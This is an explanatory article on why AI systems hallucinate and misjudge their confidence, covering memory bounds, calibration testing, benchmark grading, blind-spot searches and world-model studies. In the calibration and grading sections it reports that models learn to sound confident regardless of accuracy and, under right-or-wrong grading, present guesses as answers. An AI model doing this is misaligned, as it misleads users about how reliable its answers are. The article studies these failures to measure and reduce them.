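With 10 bits of memory per fact, a model that forgets 10% of the facts accepts two-thirds fewer falsehoods. The reduction is this large because the model can forget whichever facts are hardest to fit into its memory. Developers can't get the same benefit by filtering the answers of a model that gives the same score to every fact and to some falsehoods. If they reject a random 10% of the claims with that score, they lose 10% of the facts and remove only 10% of the falsehoods.

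The same limit applies to a model that checks its answers in several stages if every stage uses the same stored information. Looking a claim up in an outside database avoids the limit because the database adds memory.

### Testing the theorem on small and large models

Guo and Li trained small transformers, with between 8,767 and 33,085 weights, from scratch to recognize 15,145 random 15-letter strings as facts. Each training step used all the facts and an equal number of new false strings. When a model's scores for the facts clustered at a high value, a clear group of false strings scored at that value too.

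The models needed about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the penalties they achieved. In one run that weighted facts and false strings equally, the model used 1.81 bits per fact, compared with a minimum of 1.61. That minimum corresponds to giving about a third of false strings the same score as the facts.

When Guo and Li gave more weight to facts, the models recalled facts better but accepted many more false strings and stored less information per fact. With a low weight on facts, the scores of both groups spread out instead of clustering as the theorem predicts. Guo and Li attribute this to the design of the network.

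They also checked what happens when facts are less rare. The extra information was between 12% and 20% when facts made up 0.3% or 3% of claims, and between 40% and 45% when they made up 30%. (The paper gives 0.3% as the share in the main experiment too, but 15,145 is a far smaller share of all 15-letter strings.)

The other experiment used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with about 2 billion weights. Guo and Li trained small adapters on it to recognize either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs began with real prefixes and had valid check digits. In twelve runs, the models used 14% to 22% more information than the minimum. The language model's earlier training sped up learning but didn't noticeably improve the final trade-off between memory and errors, even for ISBNs.

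The larger adapters stored an average of about 3.6 bits per fact, while recording exactly which 10,000 of the 10 trillion possible numbers are on the list takes about 31. The adapters stored 0.17 bits per weight, compared with about 2 for the small transformers, so they had enough weights to hold much more. A large model can therefore have a small memory budget for a particular set of facts.

These results are good evidence that trained networks come close to the predicted trade-off when their task is to score claims as true or false, but weaker evidence about models that write answers freely. Guo and Li cite a study by Pan and colleagues (2025), who trained models on 400,000 invented profiles. For people who appeared four times, a model with about 253 million weights was right only about 40% of the time, and one with 7.2 million weights was almost always wrong. The models wrote fluent but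 false profiles instead of leaving out what they had not learned. That matches the theory, though too little training on each profile could also produce such errors.

### When rules compete with facts for memory

A model must also use its memory for grammar, arithmetic and other patterns that apply to many cases. Xu and colleagues divide the information that a model retains from its training data into three parts:

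$$I(W;S) = I(W;\Theta) + I(W;B \mid \Theta) + I(W;K \mid \tilde{Z})$$

$W$ is the trained model and $S$ is its training data. The terms on the right measure the information $W$ contains about general rules, about isolated facts that the rules don't determine, and about which examples happened to be in $S$.

If the total information a model can store is fixed, storing rules leaves less room for isolated facts. Suppose a model has 100,000 bits for 10,000 isolated facts and must accept all of them. If it uses every bit for these facts, it has 10 bits per fact and accepts at least 0.098% of false claims. If rules take up 40,000 bits, it has 6 bits per fact, and the minimum rises to 1.6%. If it uses another 10,000 bits to remember which examples it saw, it has 5 bits per fact, and the minimum rises to 3.1%.

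The rules may still be worth storing, because they let the model work out facts that it would otherwise have to memorize. The bound covers only facts that no rule can supply. It assumes that these facts are random, independent of the rules and rare among possible claims, and that the model recalls them all.

Xu and colleagues tested the idea on transformers with 0.66 million to 18.4 million weights. The training data consisted of invented relationships that worked like family ones. For example, if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a rule implies that Carol is Alice's grandmother. The training data included all 24,704 isolated facts and some of the facts that followed from them. When the researchers raised the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 without changing the number of training examples, models of the same size generally accepted more false versions of the isolated facts.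 Larger models made fewer of these errors.

In another test, the researchers varied the share of training data made up of facts that followed from rules. Small and medium-sized models generally made the fewest errors when this share was intermediate, while larger models were less affected by it. Adding examples of a rule can therefore make a small model worse at recognizing isolated facts, even when all of those facts remain in the training data.

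The way Xu and colleagues counted errors makes the cause less certain. They set the threshold at the lowest score of any true fact, including facts that follow from rules. If a model failed to work out one of the facts that follow from rules, the threshold would drop and let in more falsehoods, even if the model remembered every isolated fact perfectly. They also did not measure how much information the models used for rules and facts, and they describe the evidence as qualitative.

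### Confidence far from the training data

A classifier can also become more confident as its inputs become less like its training data. Suppose a system classifies fruit as ripe or unripe from a colour reading between 0 and 10, and computes its confidence that the fruit is ripe as $1/(1+e^{-(x-5)})$, where $x$ is the reading. At a reading of 7, its confidence is 88%. If the sensor breaks and gives a reading of 50, its confidence exceeds 99.99999%. The system has learned that higher readings mean riper fruit, but it cannot represent that a reading is too high to make sense.

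*Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data and How to Mitigate the Problem* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves that a large class of neural networks makes highly confident predictions on inputs far from the training data. Because a ReLU network only multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero, it divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. An input that keeps moving away in a straight line eventually stays in one region, where the score of each possible answer changes at a constant rate. Unless two answers tie for the fastest increase, one answer's lead over the others grows without limit, and the network converts that lead into a probability that approaches 100%.

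The researchers reduced the problem by training networks to give low confidence on noise. This helps with inputs that resemble the noise, but the theorem still applies further away. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) shows that, for networks that choose between two answers, averaging over a range of plausible weights can cap confidence below 100%, however far the input is from the training data.

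The 2019 theorem does not directly describe current language models. Most of them rescale their internal numbers before computing the final scores, so one answer's lead over the others can't grow without limit. Their text input also consists of tokens from a fixed list, so a token can't move infinitely far away. But neither feature guarantees low confidence on unfamiliar questions. With two possible answers, a score lead of 10 gives 99.995% confidence.

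A question can also be unfamiliar even when all its words are common. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. A model that has seldom seen this comparison may answer "lead" because lead is usually associated with weight. A method that flags only inputs far from the training data could miss this error.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

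OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a short account of research by Kalai and colleagues, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The research paper describes a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. The lower bounds for calibrated models don't apply to this system because it isn't calibrated as a generator of text. Das and Srivastava's result doesn't apply either if the system never makes an unsupported statement.

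The example assumes that the database has room for its contents. Guo and Li also let their model reject any claim, which amounts to abstaining, but the model lacks the memory to identify exactly which claims to reject. They conclude that a model that recalls any facts would need unlimited memory to eliminate false positives. This is true when the number of possible claims grows without limit. When the number is finite, a system can store some facts exactly and abstain on everything else.

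The larger Qwen adapters stored 3.6 bits per fact on average. With that much memory for each of the 10,000 random numbers in the earlier example, a system could store an exact list of only about 1,000 of them. It would never accept a false number, but it would miss the rest of the real ones. If it used the same memory as efficiently as possible to recognize all 10,000, it would also accept about 8% of false numbers, or some 800 billion.

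OpenAI is therefore right that no theorem forces a system to hallucinate, since it can always abstain more. But with fixed memory, abstaining more means giving up correct answers. The number given up depends on how much memory is available for the facts in question, and nobody has measured that memory in the large commercial models for subjects such as court cases or book references. Guo and Li suggest that it is likely to be small for these subjects, because each item is rare and nothing else in the training data implies it.

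Developers can also train the model further on a set of facts, which can give those facts more of its memory, or add a search tool to supply facts that the weights don't hold. A model that is able to abstain may still guess if its developers reward correct answers and give no credit for "I don't know", as "Finding blind spots and measuring confidence" explains.

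## Finding blind spots and measuring confidence

Answers given at 80% confidence should be wrong about one time in five, so a single error doesn't show that the system's confidence was too high. An evaluator has to collect many answers, check them against a source independent of the system, and look for groups of cases where confidence and accuracy differ.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

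To measure calibration, an evaluator asks questions with known answers, groups the system's answers by stated confidence, and calculates the share of each group that is right. Suppose a model answers ten questions about drug doses, five at 80% confidence and five at 60%. If it gets four of the first five and three of the second five right, its confidence matches its accuracy in both groups.

If the system had got only three of the five answers given at 80% confidence right, it would be overconfident by 20 percentage points in that group. Expected calibration error, a common summary, averages these gaps, weighting each group by its number of answers. Here it would be 10 points, because the 60% group makes up half the answers and has no gap.

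Ten answers are too few to test a model's calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that gives five answers at 80% confidence has only a 41% chance of getting exactly four right. With 400 answers at that confidence, its measured accuracy would usually be within 4 percentage points of 80%.

Kalai and colleagues describe several standards of calibration, using the statistician A. P. Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. The weakest requires only that the average forecast match the share of days with rain. Dawid's own standard is much stricter. It must rain on 10% of the days with a 10% forecast, 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, and so on for every probability the forecaster announces. But a forecaster can meet even this standard without being useful. If it rains on 30% of days and the forecaster announces 30% every morning, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't show which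 days are more likely to have rain.

The dose model also meets Dawid's standard, but its errors have a pattern:

| Stated confidence | Adults' doses | Children's doses | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 of 4 right | 0 of 1 right | 4 of 5 right |
| 60% | 3 of 3 right | 0 of 2 right | 3 of 5 right |

The model is wrong about every child, at an average confidence of 67%. Its underconfidence about adults cancels this out in the totals.

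An evaluator should choose groups of questions before seeing the results, or confirm any pattern on new questions. Suppose a system gets three of ten questions wrong. There are 120 ways to pick three questions out of ten, so if the errors fell at random, someone who tried 20 different groups of three would have a one-in-six chance of finding the group that contained all three errors.

### Choosing which confidence to measure

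A language model can express confidence by stating a percentage, using a word such as "certainly", or giving the tokens of its answer a high probability. An evaluator can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answer stays the same. These measures may disagree. A model might write that it is 95% sure a bridge opened in 1931 while assigning the tokens for that year a probability of 40%, and give three other years when asked several more times.

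Training can teach a model to sound confident regardless of how likely it is to be right. Mohsin and colleagues explain that this can happen because developers often train models on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. They also report that models systematically overestimate their chance of being correct.

A simple check is to group answers by the confidence word they contain and compare how often each group is right. If answers containing "certainly" are right 71% of the time and answers containing "probably" are right 70% of the time, users should ignore both words. The same model's token probabilities might still separate right answers from wrong ones, so a good result for one measure of confidence is little evidence that another is reliable. The evaluator should test the measure users will see.

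### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Suppose two models have learned the answers to the same 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions and nothing that helps with the other 40, which have four options each. One model abstains on those 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 10 more right and 30 wrong, and scores 70, so a developer who chooses the higher score will choose the model that presents guesses as answers.

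Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit, but its scale can still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests would not change much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. Giving models a search tool doesn't remove the incentive either, because guessing still scores better than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing.

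They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 75%, an error loses 3 points. (The paper gives 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model with 80% confidence gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with 60% confidence loses 0.6. In the example with 100 questions, the model that abstains still scores 60, and the one that guesses falls to 70 − 90, or −20.

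Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have long deducted points for errors. Kalai and colleagues mainly add that the instructions should state a confidence target and that the main benchmarks should adopt this practice. If the penalty for errors isn't stated, a model that answers less often does better when the penalty is heavy, and one that answers more often does better when it is light. The ranking then depends on a number the models weren't given. When the target is stated, one model can do best at every setting by adjusting how often it answers.

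Stated targets also make it possible to test a model's calibration without asking it for percentages. Suppose a model faces the same 1,000 questions twice. With a 50% target it answers 800 and gets 620 right, and with a 75% target it answers 600 of those and gets 540 right. Its accuracy is above the target both times, at 77.5% and 90%. But only 80 (40%) of the 200 answers it withheld the second time were right. The model should have withheld those at the 50% target too, but its accuracy on the 600 easier questions kept the overall figure above 50%.

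### How often frontier models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of factual questions that penalizes wrong answers but not abstention. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the benchmark, reported at launch that frontier models scored only slightly above zero on a scale from −100 to 100, where zero means equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

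Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The best models now give far more right answers than wrong ones.

The company's summary gives only some of the figures for each model. The others follow if the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which fits the company's description of it:

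| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the benchmark, so it would win on an ordinary test, but it makes more than four times as many errors as Gemini 4 Carbon. Which of the two is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher if a wrong answer loses less than about half the points a right answer earns. At the 3-point penalty for a 75% confidence target, it would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45, although both might answer differently if the instructions stated that penalty.

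The benchmark also reports an easily misread "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. The figures above imply a rate of about 69% for Claude Fable 5.1, but only about 24% of the answers it gave were wrong. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score is not in the top three, so it got at most about 48% of the questions right.

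Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private to check whether the public ones have leaked into training data and inflated the scores. Across 86 models, the average score on the public questions was 0.2 points lower than on the private ones, and the two sets ranked the models almost identically. This is good evidence that the models had not memorized the public questions. The comparison does not show that the benchmark covers everything users ask about, because the same company chose the subjects for both sets.

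### Searching among confident answers

Developers usually test a system on examples set aside from its training data. These examples have the same gaps as the rest of the data. If nobody collected European letters, the mail sorter won't be tested on them either.

An evaluator who collects fresh examples still has to find the errors among many correct answers. Checking low-confidence answers first is a common way to save effort, but it misses the errors that the system makes with high confidence. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) searched among the confident answers instead. One of their examples is a classifier that learned from pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats, and so confidently labels a white dog as a cat.

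One method for finding blind spots first groups confident answers whose inputs have similar features. A person then checks a few answers from each group. The method directs more of the checks to groups where errors turn up, but still samples the others now and then.

Suppose the mail sorter has read 10,000 addresses, each with 98% confidence. It misread 40% of the 500 on letters with foreign stamps and 1% of the rest. That makes 295 errors, so the sorter is right 97% of the time and looks almost perfectly calibrated. A person who checks 100 letters at random will find about three errors and probably see no pattern in them.

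Now suppose the evaluator sorts the letters into 20 groups of 500, one of which holds the foreign stamps. Checking three letters from each group takes 60 checks and has a 78% chance of finding at least one error among the foreign letters. If the remaining 40 checks go to that group, they will find about 16 more errors. An isolated error in another group might divert a few checks, but further checks there would mostly find correct readings.

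The method depends on a feature that separates the bad cases from the rest. If the evaluator recorded only the size of each envelope, the European letters would be scattered over all 20 groups and no group would stand out. The method also needs someone who can recognize the right answer, which is easy for a digit and much harder for an obscure legal question.

### Finding situations that an agent confuses

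An agent trained in a simulator may be unable to represent a difference that exists in the real world. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Ramakrishnan and colleagues looked for such cases using feedback from an oracle, such as a person who knows the task.

For example, a driving simulator might contain cars but no ambulances. An agent trained in it then sees an ambulance behind it as just another car and stays in its lane. If 5% of the vehicles that come up behind it in real traffic are ambulances on a call, a person supervising the agent would accept its behaviour 95 times out of 100 and correct it the other five. These 100 situations look identical to the agent, so the mixed verdicts are a sign that it is missing something.

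A majority vote would wrongly label the situation safe, so the method has to combine many verdicts while allowing for rare problems. An evaluator would need 59 such encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one ambulance. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used the combined verdicts to train a second model that predicts where the agent has blind spots, including situations nobody has checked. The agent can then ask for help when it reaches a predicted blind spot.

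A person's correction shows directly that an agent's action was unacceptable, while a demonstration, in which the person does the task, shows only where the two would act differently. For example, if the person changes lanes and the agent would not, both choices may be acceptable.

*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) models a different case, in which an agent starts out aware of only some of the possible states and adds each new one to its list on reaching it. The analysis assumes that undiscovered states are, with high probability, no more valuable than the average known one. The model suits an agent that can recognize when a state is new. The driving agent still needs outside feedback because the ambulance looks like a familiar car in its inputs.

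Kalai and colleagues point to methods that compare a language model's answers to related questions. If a model names an author when asked who wrote a book, but denies that the author wrote it when asked about the author's works, at least one answer is wrong. An evaluator can detect this error without knowing who wrote the book, but will miss a mistake that the model repeats however the question is worded. Benchmark results for separate subjects can also reveal weak areas. Artificial Analysis compares models by field and, for software questions, by programming language, which helps only if the weakness matches one of those categories.

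### Good directions from a bad map

A system that gives the right answers may have an accurate internal picture of its environment, or it may rely on patterns that work only in familiar cases. Researchers frame this as the question of whether the system has a "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term covers many things, from video generators to learned simulators, so how to interpret each result below depends on what the researchers meant by it.

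In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan. Each training example listed the start and destination of a taxi ride, followed by compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes and another from random walks through the streets. Both almost always proposed a legal next turn, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

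The researchers then added detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% when they replaced 1% of turns, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk model still produced 97% valid routes when they replaced half of all turns.

Checking only whether the next move is legal can miss this weakness. For example, in a game where players take turns dropping discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, almost every move is legal because the columns are rarely full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board would suggest a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

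Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should allow the same directions from there. The shortest-route model scored 10% on this test and the random-walk model 50%, while a perfect map would score 100%. Another test checked whether the models could tell two situations apart by finding the directions that are legal in one but not the other. The shortest-route model found 20% of these, and the random-walk model found nearly all of them. But the map the team drew from the random-walk model's routes still had impossible streets that passed over other streets.

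Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk model and concluded instead that it had a good map and used it. They could read the taxi's current position from the model's internal numbers with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. In 200 tests, they changed this internal position to another intersection, and the model chose the right move for the new intersection 93% of the time. It never did so when they left the position alone.

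The model's mistakes came largely from losing track of its position on the map. The model stores thousands of intersections in a small space, so their signals overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for another intersection can become stronger than it. This often does no harm, because the model stores intersections with the same legal turns close together.

The signal weakened most when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of situations on ordinary rides fit this description, compared with 5.4% in the test that produced the strange map. An evaluator who tested the model on rides like those in its training data would rarely have seen the problem.

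When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct position, the share of rides with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. In a detour test, successful rides rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so most of the failures remained. The shortest-route model was also much worse internally, and the team could read only 12.7% of its intersections with 90% accuracy. The original verdict therefore holds for this model, which failed almost at once on detours. Researchers still use it as a test case, as in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026). The random-walk model's bad behaviour, however, was misleading evidence of a bad map.

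### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Another way to test what a model has learned is to give it a new task that depends on the same facts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

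The researchers then trained the model a little further to predict the force on each planet. In Newton's theory, that force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them. The model predicted the forces poorly, and when the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a different and meaningless one for each of five sets of solar systems. Three of the five formulas did not include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a simpler predictor that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

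Models trained to predict the next move in the board game Othello learned the differences between boards that affect which moves are legal, and treated boards with the same legal moves as alike. When the models were trained further to draw the board, they often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on the wrong board matched those on the real one. A new task that depends on where the pieces are would expose this blind spot, which no test of legal moves can reveal.

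*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbit failure to how the model received its data. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it couldn't have worked out the force. Models learned the layout of space better when given fewer bins, or plain numbers with some noise added in training.

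The number of past positions the model was given also mattered. Given many, it fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did. Given only the last few, it formed internal representations of force. An ellipse predicts an undisturbed orbit as well as Newton's law does, so a model with a long history would gain little accuracy by learning the law. The orbit study is strong evidence that a model can predict accurately without learning the underlying law, but not that transformers can't learn one.

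### What a capable agent must have learned

One theorem seems to suggest the opposite. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that can reach a sufficiently varied set of long goals must have learned to predict its environment. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. A goal consists of up to $n$ steps in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's chance of success on each goal must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

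The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens 70% of the time. Someone offers it a choice of two goals: that the door opens on at most $k$ of 100 pushes, or that it opens on more than $k$. A capable robot will pick the second goal when $k$ is 50 and the first when $k$ is 90. The value of $k$ at which it switches, about 70, reveals the probability that its behaviour reflects. If the true probability of some outcome is $P$, the error in this estimate is at most

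$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an agent that achieves 101-step goals at 90% of the best possible success rate, the estimate of a 50% probability is off by at most 7.5 percentage points. The error shrinks as the goals get longer. Richens and colleagues also prove that no such bound holds for an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, because it needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers agents that can't see everything.

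The theorem is consistent with the taxi and orbit studies. It requires competence at varied goals, which neither model had. The shortest-route model reached its destinations from a normal start but seldom after a few detours, and the orbit model pursued no goals. Richens and colleagues also use a different standard from those studies. They require only accurate probabilities of what happens next, which a model can have without a law of gravity that it could apply to a new task.

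An evaluator cannot easily establish that an agent is competent across so many goals, because success on a benchmark shows competence only at the goals in it. The theorem also allows an agent to be ignorant of rare events. For the same agent, the error on an event with a probability of 1% can be as large as 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the probability itself. A robot could meet every condition of the theorem and still act as if a valve that sticks once in 100 times never sticks.

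## Choosing which limit to relax

A robot that treats a sticking valve as reliable may lack a sensor that detects the sticking, the memory to store such a rare event, or enough training examples to learn about it. Each problem needs a different remedy, and the wrong one can be expensive without correcting the robot's mistake.

### Finding out whether a limit is to blame

If the task has a known bound, the evaluator can start by comparing the system with it. No system that sees only the kitchen camera's picture can classify more than 70% of grey clouds correctly. A system that gets 69% right is almost at the bound, so its owner needs another sensor to improve it much. A system that gets 58% right could gain 12 percentage points by always giving the more likely answer.

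Most real tasks have no known bound, so the evaluator has to change one resource at a time and see which errors disappear. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about spare parts and gets 600 right. With the right catalogue page in its context, it gets 900 right. With ten times as many reasoning tokens but no page, it gets 610, and with both it gets 960, so missing facts are the main problem. If neither change makes a right answer wrong, at least 50 questions need both the page and the extra reasoning, and testing each change separately would not have revealed them. The last 40 questions omit the year the machine was built, so if the right part depends on the year, even an expert with the catalogue could not answer them.

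The evaluator should also repeat the original test unchanged, because a model's answers vary from run to run. If the score differs by 10 between identical runs, the 10 extra right answers from longer reasoning could be due to chance.

Poor training can cause errors that look like a lack of memory. Training is the more likely cause if more passes over the same data remove the errors with no added weights, or if the model answers a question correctly in one wording but not in another. Poor training probably caused the errors of the Qwen adapters described earlier.

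| Symptom | Likely limit | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts fail too when they get only the system's input | Sensing | Another sensor, or a question to the user | Cases that the new input also confuses |
| Wrong on rare facts, right with the document in context | Memory in the weights | Retrieval or a larger model | Failed searches, or facts too rare to learn |
| Right on a short text, wrong on a long one | Usable context | Fewer and better-chosen passages | Evidence that the selection leaves out |
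| Errors increase with the number of steps | Computation | Longer reasoning or a program | Slips, delay and wrong inputs to the program |
| Errors increase with time since training | Outdated information | Search or continual learning | Forgetting, and changes nobody recorded |
| More of every resource changes nothing | Probably training | Different examples or a different training goal | Cases the new examples omit |

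### What each remedy costs

An extra sensor can make a system more accurate but have no value if it doesn't change what the owner should do. The heat sensor described earlier raises the kitchen system's accuracy from 70% to 83%. But if a missed fire is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the owner should sound the alarm whenever the chance of smoke is above 4.8%. That chance is still 5.1% when the sensor doesn't trip, so the owner should sound the alarm for every cloud, with or without the sensor. A sensor that trips for 95% of smoke clouds instead of 90% would lower the chance to 2.6%. The owner could then ignore clouds that don't trip it, and the average loss per cloud would fall from 0.70 to the equivalent of 0.44 false alarms.

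Retrieval means searching a collection of documents and putting the results in the model's context. The model no longer needs to store the documents' facts in its weights, and anyone who can edit the documents can correct them. But the model has to read extra text for each question, and the search adds a new source of error. If the search finds the right page for 90% of questions and the model reads that page correctly 95% of the time, retrieval supplies right answers to 85.5% of questions. Retrieving more pages may include some of the right ones the search missed, but similar passages compete for the model's attention.

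Tools can also take over computation. A model that loses track of a long puzzle may be able to write a short program that solves it. The model still has to recognize that it needs a program and give it the right inputs. A program that receives a wrong number will usually return a wrong answer without warning.

A larger model can recall more facts without a search, but the gain is small relative to the increase in size. In Li's 2026 test of obscure facts, ten times as many weights raised the score by about 16 percentage points. The limit may then become how often each fact appears in the training data, since extra capacity doesn't help with facts that rarely appear there.

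Developers can make better use of the same weights by removing junk text from the training data or marking the useful text. In the telephone directory example with junk text, a marker would raise the number of entries learned from about 10 million to about 105 million, if it worked as well as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. Removing text is riskier than marking it, because the model cannot learn rare material that a filter discards as junk. Xu and colleagues' 2026 experiments suggest that the right mixture may also depend on the model's size.

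Continual learning, in which a system keeps training while in use, suits environments that change. But when memory is limited, new facts can displace old ones. The system also needs repeated testing, because earlier calibration results were measured on different weights.

Abstention doesn't require new information, but it leaves someone else to answer. On the AA-Omniscience benchmark described earlier, Gemini 4 Carbon left about 37% of questions unanswered or only partly answered. If a company received 10,000 similar questions a day, people might have to handle 3,700 of them. At five minutes each, that would take more than 300 hours a day, so the company would need about 40 full-time staff or a system that abstains less often.

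### When more thought is worth the delay

Longer reasoning can improve an answer without new data or equipment, but it takes time and money. In 1968, James Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they can be expected to improve a decision. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed the idea for artificial intelligence. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the value of a computation $c$, for an agent with beliefs $b$, essentially as

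$$\text{VOC}(c, b) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\left[\max_{a} \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid b']\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid b] - \text{cost}(c)$$

Here $b'$ stands for the beliefs the agent may have after the computation, and $U(a)$ is the value of action $a$. The first term is the average value of the best action after thinking, and the second is the value of the best action now. If no available computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

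Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, applied this approach to intensive care. In their example, a 75-year-old woman suddenly has trouble breathing, and a computer has to recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. Waiting could lead to cardiac arrest if her lungs are failing, but if they are not, the ventilator exposes her to a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia.

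Some invented values show how the calculation works. Suppose the outcomes have these values on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Lungs failing | Lungs not failing |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 60 | 80 |
| No ventilator | 0 | 100 |

The ventilator is the better choice if the chance of failure is above 25%. The computer's current estimate is 30%, so using the ventilator now has an expected value of 74. A full calculation would change the estimate to either 10% or 50%, with equal probability. The best choice would then be no ventilator at 10%, worth 90, or the ventilator at 50%, worth 70. An instant calculation would therefore raise the expected value by 6 points, from 74 to 80.

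Now suppose each minute of delay takes 10 points off the value of the ventilator for a patient whose lungs are failing. A one-minute calculation then gains 3.5 points, and a three-minute one loses 1.5. The computer should finish the calculation only if it takes less than 2.4 minutes.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make further calculation worthwhile. If the full calculation would change the estimate to either 30% or 70%, there would be a lot of uncertainty about the patient's lungs, but the computer would recommend the ventilator in both cases. The calculation would therefore have no benefit, and any delay would be a loss.

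A partial calculation can therefore be enough. Horvitz and colleagues tested a method that computes upper and lower bounds on a probability and gradually narrows the gap. On a medical model with 37 variables, the gap typically halved every 36 seconds on a computer of the time. Solving all 144 parts of one version of the problem, at 12 seconds each, would have taken almost half an hour. But if the bounds were 40% and 65% after 72 seconds, the computer could already recommend the ventilator. Horvitz had argued in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) that a rough method can have a higher expected value than a complete analysis when delay makes the outcome worse.

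### Why looking one step ahead stops too early

An agent that values each computation separately may stop too soon. Suppose a known treatment works 70% of the time, and a new treatment's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The agent can simulate the new treatment on one patient at a time. One success raises its estimate from 50% to 67%, which is still below 70%, so no single simulation can change the choice. But two successes in a row, which happen a third of the time, raise the estimate to 75%. Being able to run two simulations therefore raises the expected success rate by 1.7 percentage points. If the agent counts the computation for each simulation as a loss of 0.5 points, and runs the second only when the first succeeds, the average loss is 0.75 points, which is less than the gain.

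In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) proved that the best policy continues computing whenever the one-step rule does. But the one-step rule can stop when the best policy would continue, as the treatment example shows. *Learning to select computations* (2017) attributes to Russell and Wefald a definition that avoids this problem by counting everything the agent could go on to compute. Applying that definition takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible sequences grows quickly.

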